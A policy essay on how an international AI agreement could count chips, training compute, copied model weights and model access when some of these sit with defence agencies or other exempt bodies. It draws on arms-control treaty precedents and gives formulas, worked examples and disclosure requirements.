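Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. If a ministry hides its chips, the total that includes them is only as reliable as the ministry's own report.

The public record of who owns AI chips has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. An agency that put 20,000 chips in one building would be conspicuous, but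 it might escape notice if it divided them among four buildings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips using sales records and other methods. The project's Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree to control AI together, assumes that a cheating state hides the other 1.5 per cent, or about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips. The project calculates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Plan A describes how an agreement could go well, so these figures may be optimistic.

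Leaving secret chips out of the count makes them lawful without making them easier to find, so a rival that discovered them would have no violation to report. Counting them, however, puts honest states at a disadvantage, because they give up chips that a cheating state keeps. This disadvantage is more serious the more chips a state could hide. A hidden 1.5 per cent would probably be tolerable under a cap meant to slow development, but a hidden 20 per cent would not.

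### Four rules applied to one transfer

The sublimit, offset and normal-practice test of the CFE Treaty and its 1991 settlement can all be written as formulas. Applying these to AI chips is an inference from those precedents, not a published proposal. In the formulas, H is counted holdings, E is exempt holdings, C is the cap, S is a sublimit on exempt holdings, and E₀ is the number the exempt body held in past practice.

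Full count: H + E ≤ C

Sublimit: H ≤ C and E ≤ S

Offset: H ≤ C − E

Baseline: H + max(0, E − E₀) ≤ C

The expression max(0, E − E₀) means that exempt holdings count only to the extent that they exceed past practice.

Suppose a company at a cap of 100,000 chips (C) moves 20,000 to a defence agency and then buys 20,000 more, so it holds 100,000 again (H). The agency has no other chips at the time, so it holds 20,000 (E), although it normally held 5,000 in past years (E₀). The sublimit is 10,000 (S).

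| Rule | Calculation | Excess | Largest lawful total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt chips ignored | 100,000 − 100,000 | 0 | No limit |
| Full count | 100,000 + 20,000 − 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Sublimit | 20,000 − 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Offset | 100,000 − (100,000 − 20,000) | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Baseline | 100,000 + (20,000 − 5,000) − 100,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 |

The full count and the offset always give the same total, but they have different legal meanings. Under a full count, the agency's chips are subject to the cap, and any accompanying inspections would normally also apply to them. Under an offset, the agency's chips stay outside the cap, and the company has to reduce its own holdings to compensate. An offset can settle a dispute, as one did in 1991, when a government refuses to concede that the cap covers its armed forces. It is harder to justify when the company has no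 say over how many chips the agency acquires.

With a sublimit, only the agency is in breach, even though the company bought the extra chips. If the agency gives up 10,000, both bodies comply and 110,000 chips remain. A sublimit is better for secrecy, because an inspector could confirm that the agency has no more than 10,000 chips without publishing the exact number. An offset reveals that number whenever the company is at its limit. If the company may have only 80,000 chips, anyone can work out that the agency has 20,000.

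A fixed deduction would protect the secret and keep the lower total. The company's limit would be C − S, or 90,000, however many chips the agency had, and the agency could have at most 10,000. In the example, each would be 10,000 chips over its limit. But the company would lose room for 10,000 chips even if the agency had none.

The baseline rule avoids penalizing an agency that has always had some chips, but it works only if E₀ is fixed. If the parties recalculated E₀ every year as the average of the past three years, the agency's 20,000 chips would raise it from 5,000 to 10,000, then 15,000, and then 20,000. The number counted against the cap would fall from 15,000 to zero in three years, although no chip had moved. E₀ should also come from a date before negotiations began, so that nobody can build up exempt holdings in preparation.

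Under every rule, the count also depends on the unit. Scher and colleagues measure chips in H100-equivalents, based on computing speed. If the 20,000 replacements were Nvidia B300s, they would equal about 68,000 H100s. If the company's other chips were H100s and the cap was 100,000 H100-equivalents, the company would be about 48,000 over the cap, even without counting the agency's chips.

Plan A would count chips against a cap when factories make them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan in which countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots and auction permits to build them, which companies could trade. Because a permit covers building a chip, moving finished chips to an agency would presumably free no allowance, and the company would need 20,000 new permits to replace them. For new chips, this gives much the same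 result as a full count, provided that suppliers to the armed forces also need permits.

### Training split between two bodies

A model's training compute should include the work of everyone who trained it:

operations counted = operations in the starting model + operations added since

If a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations and an exempt laboratory trains it further with 0.5 × 10²⁴, the training totals 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, although neither organization has used more than 10²⁴.

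The draft agreement would catch this split. The laboratory's work would take the main run over 10²⁴ operations if it counted as a continuation of that run, and would exceed the separate limit of 10²³ if it counted as post-training. The draft is less clear about smaller steps. Five bodies could each add 0.8 × 10²³ operations of post-training, for a total of 4 × 10²³. Article IV sets its limit for "any post-training run", so on a literal reading each of the five would comply. Inspectors from the United States and China would still have to approve each run, because it exceeds 10²² operations, and they could refuse. Adding up the operations over the model's history would remove the need to rely on the inspectors' judgement.

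Some fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning above 15 per cent under a US reporting order that President Trump has since revoked. An exemption for small amounts of fine-tuning should apply to the total done on a model, because otherwise three bodies could each add 10 per cent and none of the extra 30 per cent would count.

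Distillation is harder to add up. In this technique a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, gives a formula for the operations in such a run:

F = 6 × Nₛ × D + 2 × Nₜ × D + 2 × Nₛ × D_gen

Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the student and the teacher. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the student trains on. The last term applies only if the student generates some of its own training text, and D_gen is the number of tokens in that text.

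Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 100 billion, using a trillion tokens of text that the student did not write. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² operations, and running the teacher takes 2 × 10²³. If an exempt agency ran the teacher and gave the company the results, the company's own computers would have performed only 23 per cent of the total operations.

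The formula leaves out the teacher's own training. Adding all of it would be excessive, because a small model that learned from a teacher trained with 10²⁵ operations would then count as more than 10²⁵ operations. But if none of it counts, an exempt laboratory could train a model above the cap and pass on much of its ability through a student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving in computation when a developer reuses a model. The student's 6 × 10²² operations would then count as up to 6 × 10²³. Regulators could also sensibly require inspection of any student whose teacher was above the cap, though Pistillo and Villalobos don't propose this.

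Regulators could also count a developer's total activity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes rules that would apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research, or its yearly computing use, passed a certain amount. Splitting the work among several models would not avoid these rules, but splitting it among several organizations might, as with the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

Governments cannot yet check these sums independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' self-reported figures. None has a technical way to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run, or that it has not used distillation, fine-tuning or training split across reporting boundaries to stay below a threshold.

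### Copied weights

A company that gives an agency a chip has one chip fewer, but a company that sends a copy of a model's weights still has the model. A transfer of weights should therefore add to the recipient's holdings without reducing the sender's.

Suppose a rule let a company keep a powerful model at no more than five sites, to limit the risk of theft. The company has copies at five sites and sends another copy to a defence agency, keeping its own five. If the rule treated the copy like a chip, which the company no longer has once it sends it, the company would report four sites and could set up another, giving it six. The correct count is five for the company and one for the agency. The company's count should fall only when it deletes a copy. An inspector could confirm a deletion on one machine but couldn't rule out a backup elsewhere.

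Giving a model away should not restore any training allowance either. If a developer could regain its permitted 10²⁴ operations by handing over a model and deleting all its own copies, it could train a series of models at the cap, each for a different exempt body.

These rules for copies are inferences, but attaching duties to a copy has a precedent in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative", as Pistillo and Villalobos note. Under a rule like that, an agency could not claim that it had nothing to declare because it had trained nothing.

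### Units for access

A recipient can also use a model without having the weights. Limits on this kind of access could count organisations, users or computing time. The table compares two imaginary customers over 30 days, an agency that uses 20,000 chips around the clock and a hospital group that uses 100.

| Customer | Organisations | Users | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | 1 | 200 | 14.4 million |
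| Hospital group | 1 | 30,000 | 72,000 |

The hospital group has 150 times as many users as the agency, but the agency has 200 times as much computing time. Computing time is the better measure of how much work a customer can get from a model, particularly when one employee can direct thousands of AI agents. It also reflects some ability that a count of training operations misses. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to answer a question can usually make up for about one-hundredth as much training. An exempt agency with plenty of chips could therefore get much more out of a permitted model than an ordinary customer.

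Users and organisations matter more if the danger is a single harmful answer, because one person needs very little computing time to get instructions for a weapon. A limit on access to a model with dangerous knowledge should count the people who can use it, and an exempt body should have to report how many of its staff and contractors have accounts.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes another unit, electrical power. Large companies would receive yearly allowances for running models for consumers, for instance ten of one megawatt each, and could save or sell what they did not use. The proposal aims to improve energy efficiency and leaves out training to avoid harming research. As a security limit, it would weaken over time, because a megawatt runs about 1,400 H100s before cooling but supports more computing with each new generation of chips. It might also miss work for a defence agency, because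 the allowances cover only consumer use.

### Shared chips and double counting

Several organisations can report the same chip. Suppose a company owns 20,000 chips, a data-centre operator houses them, and a defence agency rents time on them. If all three report 20,000 chips, adding their reports would give 60,000. A national count should list each chip once, by serial number, and record its owner, operator and users in that entry.

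Dividing the chips between users requires measuring each user's use over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on hardware from caps on the operations performed in a given period. Operations are easier to divide. Over 30 days, the 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the agency uses 8.64 million and the company uses 5.76 million, their shares equal 12,000 and 8,000 chips, which still add up to 20,000.

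A cap on speed has to be counted differently. If the agency can use all 20,000 chips at night and the company can use them all by day, each counts 20,000 towards its own limit. This is double counting only if someone adds the two figures to get a national total. For the same reason, an American company's chips in Malaysia could count towards both a company cap and a country cap.

Very small groups of chips may not be counted at all, because the draft agreement requires monitoring only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network or have fast enough links between them, so a holder could not avoid monitoring by putting each rack in a different company's name. Separate groups of 16 would not be monitored, so an exempt body with many small offices could accumulate a fair number of unmonitored chips.

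### Records and disclosure

The table lists what each method would require. Where it cites a proposal, the proposal covers only the records. Applying those records to exempt bodies under these formulas is an inference.

| What is counted | Records needed | Who would disclose them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by full count or offset | Serial numbers, types and locations in both bodies | Company and agency | Chip registries appear in seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare |
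| Chips, by sublimit | The company's inventory, and confirmation that the agency is within S | Company to the regulator; agency to an inspector | Inference from the CFE Treaty |
| Chips, by baseline | Both inventories, and dated records of the agency's past holdings | Company and agency | Inference from the normal-practice test |
| Training operations | The starting model, the operations added and who performed them | Every body that trained the model | Scher and colleagues propose reports before each large run; a running total for each model is an inference |
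| Copies of weights | Recipients, locations and deletions | Sender and recipient | Inference |
| Access by computing time | Chip-hours for each customer | Data-centre operator | Usage reports appear in five of the eight proposals |

Companies already have most of this information. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI developers probably track their computing meticulously to manage costs, and the main difficulty would be sorting it by use. A developer can easily report its chip-hours for November, but it may have to decide whether an experiment with a defence agency was research, testing or customer service. Common definitions would keep two companies from reporting the same project differently.

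Regulators could then use compute accounting, which extends the comparison of power readings with customer bills to everything a company declares. This can reveal missing chip-hours and implausible labels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The method is less useful when the label is plausible, and "safety evaluation for the defence ministry" could plausibly describe many kinds of work.

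Reports from both sides of a transfer would be harder to falsify than a report from one. If a company reports sending 20,000 chips and an agency reports receiving 18,000, someone has to account for the other 2,000. Operators could supply a third record. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to notify the government before a frontier training run. These duties would fall on companies, so a regulator would need separate authority to impose them on a defence agency.

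Counting from training records requires the most disclosure from an exempt body. Scher and colleagues would require a state to provide all the training code and data, and an estimate of the operations, before a run above 10²² operations. Access would be supervised and the material protected against copying. A defence ministry that trained a model on classified intelligence would probably refuse. If the only aim were to add up operations, it could disclose the identity of the starting model and the amount of computing without disclosing the data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources among the things that verification could confirm, separately from a model's uses and test results.
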